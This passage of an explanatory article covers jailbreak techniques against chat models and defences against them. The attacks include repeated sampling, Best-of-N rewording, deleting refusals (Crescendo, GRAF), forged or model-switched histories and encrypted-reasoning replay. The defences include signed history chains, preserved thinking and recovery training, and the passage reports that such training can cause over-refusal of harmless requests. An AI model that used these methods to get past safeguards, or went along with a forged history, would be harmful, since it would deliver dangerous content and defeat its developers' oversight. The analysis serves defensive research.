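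1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.3% chance of producing a failure, a user who regenerates a response until they have made 500 attempts has about a 78% chance of seeing at least one. The chance passes 50% after 231 attempts. A test of 1,000 conversations with no failures barely rules out a 0.3% failure rate, so a model could pass that test and still be likely to fail for a user who keeps regenerating.

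The formula assumes that the attempts differ. If the software always picked the most probable token, the model would give the same answer every time, and 500 attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on repeated jailbreak attempts, notes that attempts can differ only through random changes to the request or randomness in the target or its defences.

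The paper also gives an exact way to get success rates for small numbers of attempts out of one long test. If a tester has stored M attempts at a request and s of them succeeded, the chance that N of them picked at random include a success is:

1 − C(M − s, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 100 stored attempts and two successes, a user limited to ten attempts would succeed 19% of the time.

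An automated judge's mistakes add up like a model's. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag at least one of 500 harmless answers more than 99% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating unchanged requests appeared to work on 100% of them when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The figure was 50% with a model as judge and about 42% in an informal human review. Repetition therefore seems to get harmful answers out of a model that has already refused, but a crude judge can double the apparent success rate. The paper leaves open whether some of the remaining successes are incoherent answers that the judge misclassified.

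### Changing the wording

Rewording a request between attempts can work much better than regenerating the answer. Suppose one wording in 100 has a 30% chance of producing a harmful answer and the other 99 never produce one. A randomly chosen wording then has a 0.3% chance of producing a harmful answer on the first try. A user who picks one wording at random and regenerates the answer 500 times has about a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, because 99% of wordings never produce one. Trying 500 different wordings once each raises that chance to 78%.

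In the best-known test of this approach, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of 159 harmful requests while keeping them readable. They sent up to 10,000 variants of each request. People reviewed every answer that an automated judge had flagged, and an answer counted as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

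With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack worked on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024. Asking once in plain wording had worked on 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. Most attackers would have needed far fewer than 10,000 attempts. With 100, the attack worked on 41% of the requests for Claude and 50% for GPT-4o, where the run cost $9.

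Hughes and colleagues also compared the attack with plain regeneration. On the same three models, 500 variants worked on 24–68% of the requests, 3.5 to 22 times as many as 500 repeats of the unchanged wording. This implies that plain regeneration worked on roughly 3–19%. When they removed the randomness from the models' choice of tokens, repeating the unchanged requests achieved very little.

When the researchers sent successful variants again, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. This makes a reported jailbreak harder to confirm, since a single retry will usually end in a refusal. It is less of an obstacle for an attacker, who can keep regenerating. If every successful variant had a 20% chance, ten regenerations would produce at least one more harmful answer 89% of the time.

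Forged histories can also reduce the number of attempts a jailbreak needs. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding many-shot jailbreaking cut the number needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274.

### From one request to a whole test set

Some requests are much harder to get past a model than others, so the formula for a single request doesn't apply to an average over many. If 1% of requests have a 30% chance of working on each attempt and the rest have none, the average success rate for a single attempt is again 0.3%, but 500 attempts at each request still succeed on only 1% of them.

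The results for Claude show the same thing. If every request had had a 0.6% chance of working, 500 regenerations would have succeeded on 95% of them. Plain regeneration did not get above about 19% on any of the three models. (The 0.6% is just one request out of 159, so the comparison is rough.)

Hughes and colleagues found that the average success rate S rose with the number of attempts k roughly according to a power law:

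−log S(k) = a × k^(−b)

When S is close to 100%, the left side roughly equals the share of requests that have not yet worked. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the left side.

For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, much faster than the average across requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by how p, the chance that one attempt works, varies between requests. If p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average chance that k attempts all fail is the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). After 10 attempts, 9% of the requests have not worked, and after 100 attempts 1% have not. If p were 50% for every request, only 0.1% would be left after 10 attempts. Requests with a high p tend to work early, so the average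 increasingly depends on the few with a tiny p.

More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), and, under mild conditions, only then. In the data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, they found that each request followed the exponential formula, while the averages for most models followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average improved faster than any power law. Every request eventually worked on that model, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

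Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the averages follow a true power law at all. Biroli separates the two kinds of repetition that a chat user has, rewording and regenerating. If an attacker tries N variants of a request and regenerates the answer to each one until there are M answers, the success rate is:

S(N, M) = average over requests of { 1 − [average over variants of (1 − p)^M]^N }

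Here p depends on both the request and the variant. Biroli models it as the chance of getting over a barrier. The request fixes one part of the barrier's height, and each variant sets another part at random. Biroli fitted the model's five adjustable numbers to five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 requests, 100 variants of each request and 300 answers to each variant. When fitted to at most 100 variants, the model predicted the success rate at 10,000 variants.

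In this account, the exponent b slowly rises as the attacker makes more attempts, so a power law fitted to a short test will underestimate what a persistent attacker achieves. This is consistent with Hughes and colleagues' forecasts from 1,000 attempts, which were too low for the models that turned out to be weakest. However, Biroli's evidence comes from small models, and most of the variants were made by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which only someone running the model can do. Random changes to the characters did give the same overall pattern.

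The disagreement is about the requests that are hardest to measure, yet these requests largely determine how the curve continues. A request that never worked in 1,000 attempts might have a p of one in 2,000 or one in two billion, and 1,000 attempts are too few to show which.

### Deleting refusals and warnings

A refusal that stays in the history makes the next refusal more likely, for the same reason that a forged agreement makes compliance more likely. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations that end with the same borderline request, the assistant refuses in 900 and complies in 100. It had refused something earlier in 540 of the 900, but in only 10 of the 100. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would comply in 10 of 550 cases (1.8%) after an earlier refusal and in 90 of 450 cases (20%) without one. Deleting the earlier refusal would make that model 11 times as likely to comply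 with the same request.

How much an edited history differs from a genuine conversation depends on what the user deletes. If the user deletes the refusal and everything after it, the remaining history could have arisen without any editing. If the user deletes only the exchange containing the refusal, the later replies may make less sense, because the model wrote them with the refusal in its context. Deleting a sentence from a reply creates a message that the model never gave in that form, so it requires an API or an app with editable replies.

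The first kind of deletion is part of Crescendo, a jailbreak that begins with innocent questions and moves step by step towards a harmful one. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) uses a mild example to show how much the model's own earlier answers matter. The first request asked for a short history of English profanity, the second for the history of one swear word, and the third for a paragraph using it. The model complied with the second request 36% of the time when it was sent alone and 99.99% of the time when it followed the first. It complied with the third 99.9% of the time when all three were sent in order, but only 17% of the time when the first was left out. Even with a favourable history, naming the word in the last request instead of referring back to it lowered compliance to below 1%.

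In another test, Russinovich and Salem took an answer from a successful attack and removed the sentence that had most pushed the model towards complying. The success rate stayed high. They conclude that the effect builds up over the whole conversation. If so, deleting or blocking a single suspicious sentence wouldn't do much to stop the attack.

The automated version of Crescendo uses GPT-4 to write each question. When the target model refuses, it can backtrack by deleting that exchange and trying a different question from the same point, which keeps the refusal out of the history. On 50 harmful tasks, it succeeded at least once on 49 against GPT-4 and on all 50 against Gemini Pro, although its average success rates were lower, at 56% and 83%. It often got past two defences that add ethical reminders to each message, especially when it had more turns or could backtrack. But each backtrack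 gives it another attempt, so some of the benefit would come from repetition alone.

*Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of deletion. Its attack, often shortened to GRAF, plans a series of questions. "Refinement" then rewrites the remaining questions after every answer, while "fabrication" discards exchanges in which the model keeps refusing and strips safety warnings from its other answers. The table shows the success rate on 50 requests with each of these two parts switched on or off. All six models date from 2024, and only the judge's highest harm score counted as a success.

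| Model | Planned questions only | With fabrication | With refinement | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70% | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 30% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 48% | 74% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 82% | 92% | 96% |

Fabrication added an average of 6 percentage points, with or without refinement, while refinement alone added 18. With 50 requests per model, 6 points is only three requests, so the individual rows are not very informative, but fabrication helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The gain isn't purely due to deletion, because another model also rephrased the trimmed answers and gave them new opening and closing sentences.

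Deleting refusals therefore seems to help, but less than choosing the next question well. An attacker who plans carefully also meets fewer refusals, and so has fewer to delete. A less careful user might gain more from deleting them. Tang and colleagues suggest that reordering the exchanges could weaken refusals further, but did not test this.

The comparison with Crescendo is another reason for caution about how attacks are judged. Crescendo succeeded on an average of 97% of requests across the six models when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but on only 9% when the answer had to get the judge's highest score. In one case, a request for help with an illegal gun purchase got an answer describing the penalties for it.

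### Switching models

A chat service that lets people change models during a conversation may be only as safe as the weakest model it offers. An older model may agree to a harmful request that a stronger one would refuse, especially after enough regenerations. The user can then switch to the stronger model and ask it to improve the older one's mediocre answer. The stronger model receives that answer under the assistant label, as if it had written it itself. This has the same effect as forging the history, even though every message in it is authentic.

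Switching models also undermines the reachable-history promise, because that promise covers only histories in which one model wrote every reply. For a product with three models, the promise would need to cover every mixture of their replies. Ten replies can be divided among three models in 59,049 ways, and testing each model separately covers only three of them.

One objection is that this is an ordinary gap in the training data, which developers could close by training models on conversations that change character partway through. Another is that a model that reasons before answering may detect that it would never have agreed to what the bad history shows. Stronger models sometimes do, but reasoning did not reliably protect models against forged reasoning, so relying on it here would be optimistic.

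People disagree about whether models will become resistant to such attacks as they grow more capable. One view is that a sufficiently capable model with goals of its own would resist manipulation, because being manipulated would interfere with those goals, whatever they were. The opposing view is that there is little reason to expect capability to bring robustness, because language and image models of every size have remained vulnerable to carefully designed inputs. Rodríguez Salgado's finding that some smaller models resisted a harmful history better than larger ones supports the second view, at least for now.

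Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues made the closest measurements. Their forged dialogues, designed to defeat gpt-oss-120b, also worked on GPT-5 much of the time but far less often on Claude Opus 4.7. Genuine replies from a weaker model might work better or worse than these optimised forgeries.

Claude, like GitHub's Copilot, allows such switches. Users can change models "at any point in a conversation", according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, and the new model starts with the next reply.

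Anthropic's safeguards can produce a conversation history with replies from more than one model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that automated checks on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 look for requests in areas such as hacking and biology. If they flag a request, the software normally reruns it on a less capable Opus model in the same conversation and labels the reply with that model's name. The user can then switch back to Fable, which receives the Opus reply as part of the history.

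This is less dangerous than it sounds, because the checks review everything the model reads, including earlier messages, and may well flag the original request again if it is still in the conversation. Anthropic tells users that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. The advice is meant for people with legitimate requests, but an attacker can also edit the message to try a new wording. Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before any output, including those about biology, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It does not charge for hacking requests blocked at that stage.

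### When the model ends the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its consumer apps. The models should do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks them to. They should not do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

Anthropic added the feature mainly to protect the model's possible welfare. It says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but considers the feature an easy precaution. In tests before release, Opus 4 had shown a consistent aversion to harmful tasks and tended to end harmful conversations when it could. Anthropic also sees some relevance to safeguards, but stopping jailbreaks was not the feature's primary purpose.

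After the model ends a chat, the user can't add messages to it but can start a new chat immediately. They can also edit and retry earlier messages in the ended chat, which creates a new branch. Anthropic allows this so that people don't lose long conversations that matter to them.

The exception makes the feature easy to get around. A user can go back to the last point before the trouble began, and the new branch will contain neither the ending nor the model's failed attempts to redirect them. The model is supposed to make several such attempts before ending a chat, so in the new branch it has to start over. Against jailbreaks, ending a chat therefore works much like a refusal that the user can delete.

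The ability to end chats has since become part of how Anthropic enforces its rules. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new provisions on abusive behaviour towards its models, in force since November 12. *Calling Claude a clanker probably won't cost you your account* (Wojcik, 2026) quotes the company as saying that ending chats "will remain the primary enforcement mechanism" for the new rule, which applies only to extreme cases. The announcement says models can end chats in the Claude.ai app and in Claude Code, a programming tool, but mentions no equivalent for developers using the API.

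Anthropic can also act against the account instead of the chat. Under its *Usage Policy* (2026), it can warn users it suspects of breaking any of its rules, limit their use or suspend them. An account record can connect the branches of a conversation, while the model receives only the current branch.

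## Verifying where each message came from

Russinovich and Salem propose two defences against forged replies. The provider can keep the conversation history on its own servers, so that clients never supply it, or it can sign the history it sends out and check the signature when the history comes back. Either would give the provider history provenance, which is evidence of who wrote each message and whether it has changed since.

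Both defences assume that the provider runs the model. For open-weight models, Microsoft suggests changing the model itself so that it rejects any history with an invalid signature. This probably wouldn't work against the person running the model. Their computer would need the signing key to sign the model's new replies, so they could use the same key to sign forged ones. They could also remove the check.

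### Keeping the history on the server

With server-side history, the client sends only the newest message and a conversation identifier. The server looks up the earlier messages, so users can't rewrite them by altering the request.

Microsoft worries about the cost of storing every user's chats under this approach. Plain text is cheap to store. A billion conversations of 21 kilobytes each (roughly 3,500 words) would take up 21 terabytes, which would fit on one or two large hard drives. Images, files and tool results take up far more space, and storing chats also creates privacy obligations.

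Providers therefore limit how long they keep data. OpenAI saves individual responses for 30 days by default, though its separate "conversation" records have no such limit. Google keeps interactions for 55 days for paying developers and one day for everyone else.

A conversation can also fail if the server loses track of it. In *Intermittent server-side failures of multi-turn image editing*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, a developer described an outage from 25 June to 4 July in which Google's servers returned "not found" errors when they needed the earlier turns. If the server can't find an earlier response in one of OpenAI's connection modes, OpenAI's guide tells developers to start a new chain and send the full context. This is sensible engineering, but it makes client-supplied history the backup for server-side history.

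Storing a history also doesn't show who wrote it, since developers can add their own messages to OpenAI's stored conversations. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create items*, an added assistant message can have the same form as a real model output, including an ID and a status, so the stored history may contain replies the model never gave.

OpenAI once had a stricter design. In the undated forum thread *Can't add "assistant" role message in assistant api*, developers complained that its Assistants API let them add only user messages to a conversation. One wanted to import an existing history, and another wanted to save money by reusing stored answers to common questions.

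Google's Interactions API, which *Gemini Interactions API* recommends for all new projects, has a less obvious gap. When a developer continues a stored conversation, Google carries over only the inputs and outputs, and the developer supplies the system instructions and list of tools each time. A developer could collect replies under one set of instructions and continue under another. The replies would all be genuine, but they would appear next to instructions the model didn't have when it wrote them.

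### Signing the history

With signing, the client stores the messages, and the provider attaches a message authentication code to each one. This code is a short tag, computed with a secret key, that shows whether anyone has altered the text. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes a simple way to make one. The signer joins the key to the message and hashes the result, using a function that turns any text into a short, unpredictable string. A checker with the same key repeats the calculation and compares the two strings.

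Russinovich and Salem call for digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the signer can make. A provider that checks only its own messages doesn't need anyone else to be able to check them, so an authentication code is enough.

It would be a mistake to tag each message separately. A user could then take a genuine "Yes, I can help with that" from a chat about soup and place it after a dangerous request. The code has to cover the message's surroundings too. For message number i, the provider could compute:

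tᵢ = MAC(key, conversation, i, roleᵢ, textᵢ, tᵢ₋₁)

MAC is the function that produces the code, "conversation" is an identifier for the chat, and t₀ is a fixed starting value. Each code is an input to the next one, so t₄ depends on everything in the first four messages.

The fields need an unambiguous layout. If the software ran them together, message 12 of conversation 1 and message 2 of conversation 11 would both start with "112". *aiAuthZ* (2026), a prototype for controlling what AI agents may do, avoids this by putting the fields into a standard order and format before computing its codes.

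Here is a made-up conversation:

1. The user asks how to open a neighbour's lock without a key.
2. The assistant declines.
3. The user asks how pin locks work.
4. The assistant explains.

The provider has already sent the client the codes t₁ to t₄. To continue, the client returns the four messages with their codes and adds a fifth message, which has no code yet. The server recalculates the four codes. If they match the ones the client returned, the server generates a reply and sends it with t₅ and t₆.

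Suppose the user changes message 2 from a refusal to an agreement. The server calculates a different t₂ from the one the client sent, so the check fails. The user can't work out the right code without the key, and if the codes are 256 bits long, a random guess has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right. The later codes fail too, because t₃ depends on t₂ and t₄ depends on t₃.

Other edits fail verification in similar ways. If the user deletes messages 1 and 2, message 3 moves to position 1, where its code no longer matches. A reply pasted from another chat has the wrong conversation identifier. A prefill fails because it is an assistant message with no code.

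The check still allows a user to cut the chat back. If they drop messages 3 and 4, the first two messages still match t₁ and t₂, because neither code depends on later messages. The user can then write a new third message. They can also branch the chat by cutting back to message 1 and regenerating the answer, which gets its own valid code. But they can't combine branches. If they put the regenerated answer before the old messages 3 and 4, the check fails, because the old t₃ was made from the old t₂.

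Traditional tamper-evident logs lack that tolerance for branches. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VCT* that those logs assume a single sequence that only grows, while chat users often edit their prompts and regenerate answers. Their prototype treats each edit or regeneration as a new branch and gives every branch its own chain of hashes. It then combines the ends of all the branches into one hash for the conversation, and all the conversations into one hash for the account, which the user and the server both sign.

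Xing and colleagues built this system to produce evidence for courts and auditors rather than to prevent jailbreaks, but they found that the cryptography adds little overhead. The main operations took at most a few milliseconds, and the security data added about 190 bytes (0.9%) to 21 kilobytes of text. If providers are reluctant to sign histories, this overhead is probably not the reason.

### What a valid chain still allows

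If a provider rejects every history that fails the check, every assistant message that reaches the model is one the provider really sent. The model's refusal training then has to work only on reachable histories, which is much easier to guarantee, though a few gaps remain.

The most important limitation concerns text inside a user's message. If a user types an imaginary dialogue in which the assistant agrees to help, the provider receives one user message and gives it a valid code. The code correctly shows that the user wrote the text, but it doesn't control how the model interprets it, and models sometimes identify a speaker more by style than by role marker. A user could paste in hundreds of invented exchanges this way without breaking the chain.

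The system message and the tool list also need protection. If the chain starts with the first user message, a developer can collect compliant replies under one system message and then swap in another. The provider could prevent this by treating the system message and the tool list as message 0, but any later change to either would then break the chain.

Model switching raises a similar problem, because a chain that accepts any of the provider's models lets a user start a conversation with a weak model and continue it with a strong one. Including the model's name in the chain could prevent this, but it would also stop ordinary users from switching models mid-conversation, which they like to do.

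A user could also try to get the model to write the forgery itself, perhaps by asking it to repeat some text, and the reply would then be authentic. This is another reason to link each code to the one before. The user can't remove the request without breaking the chain, so the model's input at least includes the request along with the reply.

It also matters who holds the key, because a developer can usually tell whether a made-up assistant message is one it wrote to show the model a format or one that came from its users, while the provider can't. A website that stores chat history in the visitor's browser could sign each message with its own key before sending it there, then check the signatures before passing the history to the provider. This would stop visitors from forging replies, and the website could do it without waiting for the provider. It would suit the website plugins that send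 the history with no protection.

The signing key must be kept from anyone whose edits it is meant to detect. In *aiAuthZ*, users sign their messages with their own secret keys. The resulting code covers the user, the session, a hash of the text, the time and a random number that the server accepts only once. By default, the code expires after five minutes. This stops an outsider from posing as the user or resending an old command, but it doesn't stop users from signing misleading messages themselves.

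The single-use rule would also be awkward for conversation histories, because the client of a stateless API resends all the old messages at every turn. A server that accepted each message only once would reject the second turn of every chat.

### Reject, drop or label

A provider that finds an unverified assistant message can refuse the whole request, remove the message, or keep it and tell the model it is unverified.

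Rejection gives the firmest protection and is the easiest to explain to developers, since they get an error instead of a strange answer. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for AI agents, leaves the choice to engineers but suggests that they can reject prompts whose hashes don't match and log the full request for investigation. Its hashes cover a prompt's origin, content and metadata, but a forger could compute a new hash unless the calculation also included a secret. Rejection also blocks hand-written examples, summaries of older turns, imported chats and security tests.

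Dropping a message whose code fails keeps the conversation going, but if the server drops only that message, a user could delete a refusal by damaging its code. The server could prevent this by also dropping everything after the bad message, which would have the same effect as cutting the chat back, something users can already do. However, an honest developer whose database had corrupted one old message would then lose most of the conversation.

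Labelling is the most flexible option. The provider might add a new role for text that a developer wrote on the assistant's behalf, or move the text into a user message and mark it as a quotation. Developers could keep using their examples and summaries, and the model would no longer treat a forged agreement as one it had generated.

Labelling a message's source helps only if the model takes the label into account, which would depend on its training. Apparent authorship seemed to matter in short forged dialogues but much less in many-shot prompts, so labels would probably weaken short forgeries more than long ones.

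A provider doesn't have to apply the same option to everyone. It could reject unverified messages from consumer apps, which have little need for them, and label those from developers. It could also let deployers turn on strict checking for their own accounts. A malicious developer would leave that setting off, but it would help an honest deployer whose users forge replies.

### Encrypted reasoning and replay

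Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already use cryptography to protect the model's reasoning blocks in the conversation history, but not its visible replies. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, explains that Claude's encrypted field is also used to verify that Claude generated the reasoning.

The cryptographer Matthew Green spent a weekend in May 2026 trying to break this protection and described the results in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. When Green altered any of the encrypted data, OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces returned an error. But they accepted unaltered blocks that were out of order or came from a different conversation or account. OpenAI's also accepted blocks from a different model. Green concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers' reasoning.

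The models accepted the replayed blocks and sometimes used them. In one test, a GPT-5.5 session reasoned about a social security number. Green moved the encrypted block to a new session on another account, and the same number appeared unprompted in the answer.

The providers authenticated the text of each block but not the conversation around it. A replayed block is like the "Yes, I can help with that" from the soup chat, because the model did produce that reasoning, but about something else. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) note in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that this lets people fabricate a conversation history, for example by placing compliant reasoning in an otherwise malicious exchange.

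Green reported the findings to both companies. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce them, and Anthropic said it saw no security implications in replays, though it might change its advice to developers. By August, however, Panfilov and colleagues had shown that replay could reveal hidden reasoning on all three companies' services. They decoded 315,320 blocks that developers had published in their logs, and found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials. The developers couldn't have removed these credentials because they couldn't read the blocks.

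The companies then fixed the problem. Panfilov and colleagues say in a summary for Snyk, a security company that took part in the research, that the attacks no longer work on any of the three services. They say the main type of fix was to hash details of the session into each block, so that the block passes the check only in its own conversation and for the model that produced it.

### Preserved thinking

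Anthropic's version of the fix, called preserved thinking, comes closest to a signed history. According to Anthropic's developer guide of that name, it ties each reasoning block to the system message, the tools and every earlier message, and the block fails the check if any of these changes. Only certain models can read each block, and the newest models' blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked one.

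According to Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there.

The abuse is distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs, especially its reasoning. Anthropic explains that a user could edit the conversation before a reasoning block to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The article doesn't present the check as a defence against jailbreaks.

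That purpose shapes what happens when the check fails. By default, the API returns an error, but developers can have it drop the affected blocks and continue. Dropping them is as effective as an error at preventing distillation, because the hidden reasoning never reaches the model and so can't leak. It is much less effective at preventing forged histories, because the forged text stays in the conversation and only the genuine reasoning is removed.

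The check has nothing to compare if a history contains no reasoning blocks. Anthropic allows developers to remove these blocks, and tells them to when they delete secrets or personal data from earlier messages. Its main API guide still says that earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude. So, as far as the documentation shows, someone could invent an entire history in plain text and it would pass the check.

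The check also accepts new text at the end of a conversation. When another company's model takes a turn, Anthropic tells developers to add its reply at the end as ordinary text, and Claude's earlier reasoning stays valid. The API cannot verify that another model really wrote that reply. As the guide describes it, the check seems to allow edits to the latest reply too. Each reasoning block covers what came before it, but a reply's visible text comes after its reasoning. No block covers that text until the model reasons again on the next turn, and the new block would then cover the edited version.

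The table compares preserved thinking, as Anthropic documents it, with a full chain in which the provider rejects every unverified assistant message.

| Change to the history | Full chain | Preserved thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an old reply and keep the later reasoning blocks | Rejected | Error, or the API drops the blocks and continues |
| Rewrite an old reply and remove the later reasoning blocks | Rejected | Accepted |
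| Send an invented history with no reasoning blocks | Rejected | Accepted |
| Add an invented exchange at the end | Rejected | Accepted |
| Cut the chat back and try again | Accepted | Accepted |
| Write an imaginary dialogue inside a user message | Accepted | Accepted |

Preserved thinking still makes some tampering harder. Users can't forge encrypted reasoning, and on the covered models they can no longer attach genuine reasoning to a false history. A forged history therefore has to work without the model's own reasoning. The results for forged replies suggest that this isn't much of an obstacle, since most of those attacks included no reasoning.

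Anthropic now has nearly everything it would need to sign its models' visible replies too. It already checks whether every earlier message is unchanged, and it could add a code covering the text of each reply. Deciding to stop accepting replies without that code would be harder.

### What it costs developers

Preserved thinking gives some idea of how disruptive a strict rule would be, because developers can keep the reasoning only if they leave earlier messages unchanged. Anthropic expects problems for programs that shorten old turns, insert reminders into them or change tools partway through a task. It says shortening, usually called compaction, is probably the most common reason developers will need to change their code.

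Developers who need to shorten a conversation's history can let the provider do it. Anthropic offers a test version of a feature that summarises older turns and keeps the most recent ones word for word, and OpenAI can also shorten the history on its servers. Another Anthropic feature lets developers add or remove tools without editing anything earlier in the history. Having the provider shorten the history would suit a signed history, because the provider could write the summary and give it a valid code. The developer would lose control over what the summary keeps, which may matter a great deal in a long legal or programming task.

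Developers who drop the reasoning blocks avoid rewriting their programs, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap. Leaving the history alone makes replies faster and cheaper, because providers can reuse work they have already done on a conversation if its beginning hasn't changed.

Strict checks also reject histories that were altered by accident. A developer in the forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview* reported that an agent kept crashing because Google's toolkit seemed to strip the signatures before saving conversations to a database. When the software reloaded the history, Gemini 3 rejected it. With a signed text history, a program that tidied up spaces or quotation marks could cause the same failure.

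Panfilov and colleagues propose a design for reasoning blocks meant to reduce these drawbacks. It links each block to the account, the session and the block before it, and a new branch inherits the chain up to the point where it splits off. They considered requiring that no block be missing, but removing an old block would then force the provider to recompute everything after it. For most purposes, they recommend requiring only that the remaining blocks be in the right order.

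That is a reasonable compromise for reasoning but would be a poor one for visible replies. If a developer can cut old messages out of the middle of a conversation, a user can cut out a refusal, and the remaining messages will still be in the right order. The check can't distinguish the two cases because both remove an unwanted message. A provider that wants to stop users from deleting refusals has to restrict developers' deletions too, or shorten conversations itself.

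The team also acknowledges that a chain can't stop someone from replaying an entire conversation in its original order. The replay contains nothing false. An attacker would mainly use it to return to a favourable point in a chat as often as they like, which branching already allows.

Changing the signature format also raises the problem of what to do with existing conversations. For old reasoning blocks, Panfilov and colleagues suggest accepting both formats for a limited time and letting customers submit stored conversations for new signatures after proving they own them. This works because the old blocks at least carry evidence that the provider made them, which old visible replies lack. Unless the provider still has its own copy of a reply, it can't tell whether the reply is genuine or forged, so most existing chats would have to remain unverified.

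Moving a conversation between providers may be the hardest case. A conversation from a rival service has none of the new provider's codes, so a strict rule would reject it and make it harder for customers to switch. Companies could agree on a shared system of public signatures, which would let Anthropic confirm, for example, that a reply came from OpenAI. But the signature would confirm only where the text came from. Claude might never have given the same answer, and its refusal training would still have to work with that answer in its own conversation.

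## Training models on tampered transcripts

A signature can show who wrote a reply, but some false histories will get past any provenance check. Developers can also try to train the model to respond to false histories in ways that do less damage.

The training aims to produce a model that judges its next answer on its merits, whatever the history shows it already doing. The model should still use information from the history. If a user mentioned a nut allergy ten messages ago, that should affect the recipe it suggests, and if they mentioned wanting to poison someone, it should be less willing to answer a later question about doses. It only needs to disregard precedent, so an earlier agreement to do something harmful, whether genuine or forged, isn't a reason to do it now.

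### Practising recovery

Qi and colleagues built training examples for this in three steps:

1. Take a harmful request.
2. Add the first k tokens of a harmful answer.
3. Follow them immediately with a refusal, even in the middle of a sentence.

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. For these examples, the loss is:

−log P(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

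The harmful tokens serve only as input, and the loss excludes them. If the loss covered the whole example, training would also teach the model to write the harmful opening.

The researchers used 256 of these examples to train Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model that already refused most harmful requests. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. They mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original answers, so that it would keep answering those as before, and gave these harmless examples 80% of the weight. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the same set of harmful requests before and after the training.

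| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5-token prefill | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10-token prefill | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20-token prefill | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40-token prefill | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model became much better at handling prefills and somewhat better at withstanding two attacks it had not been trained to resist. It lost little of its ordinary usefulness, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

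However, the longest prefill in this test was 40 tokens, well within the range that the model was trained on. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested prefills of up to 500 tokens of a harmful answer. At that length, a version of Gemma 2 9B with recovery training refused 47–61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. Recovery training therefore still helped beyond the lengths used in training, but much less reliably. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that the paper describes as deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens.

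These refusal rates come from a search for stock phrases in the next 50 tokens. A model that switched to a harmless answer without using one of those phrases would count as a failure, so the rates may understate how often the models recovered.

Recovery training can also reduce a model's usefulness much more than Qi and colleagues found. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured its effects on five open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. On a test of 50 harmless requests that sound harmful, Llama 3 8B answered 98% before recovery training and 26% after. It still answered 97% of ordinary requests, so testing only those would have missed the problem.

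The side effects varied widely between models. Gemma 2 9B answered all 50 requests before and after the training, but it hardly became safer. The average success rate of six jailbreaks that change only the user's message fell from 47.5% to 39.6%. Qwen2.5 14B became much safer and answered slightly more of the 50 requests, but its score for multi-turn conversation fell from 7.0 to 4.8 out of 10. These results come from researchers comparing recovery training with their own method, but they are still a good reason to measure side effects separately for each model.

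### Starting the answer again

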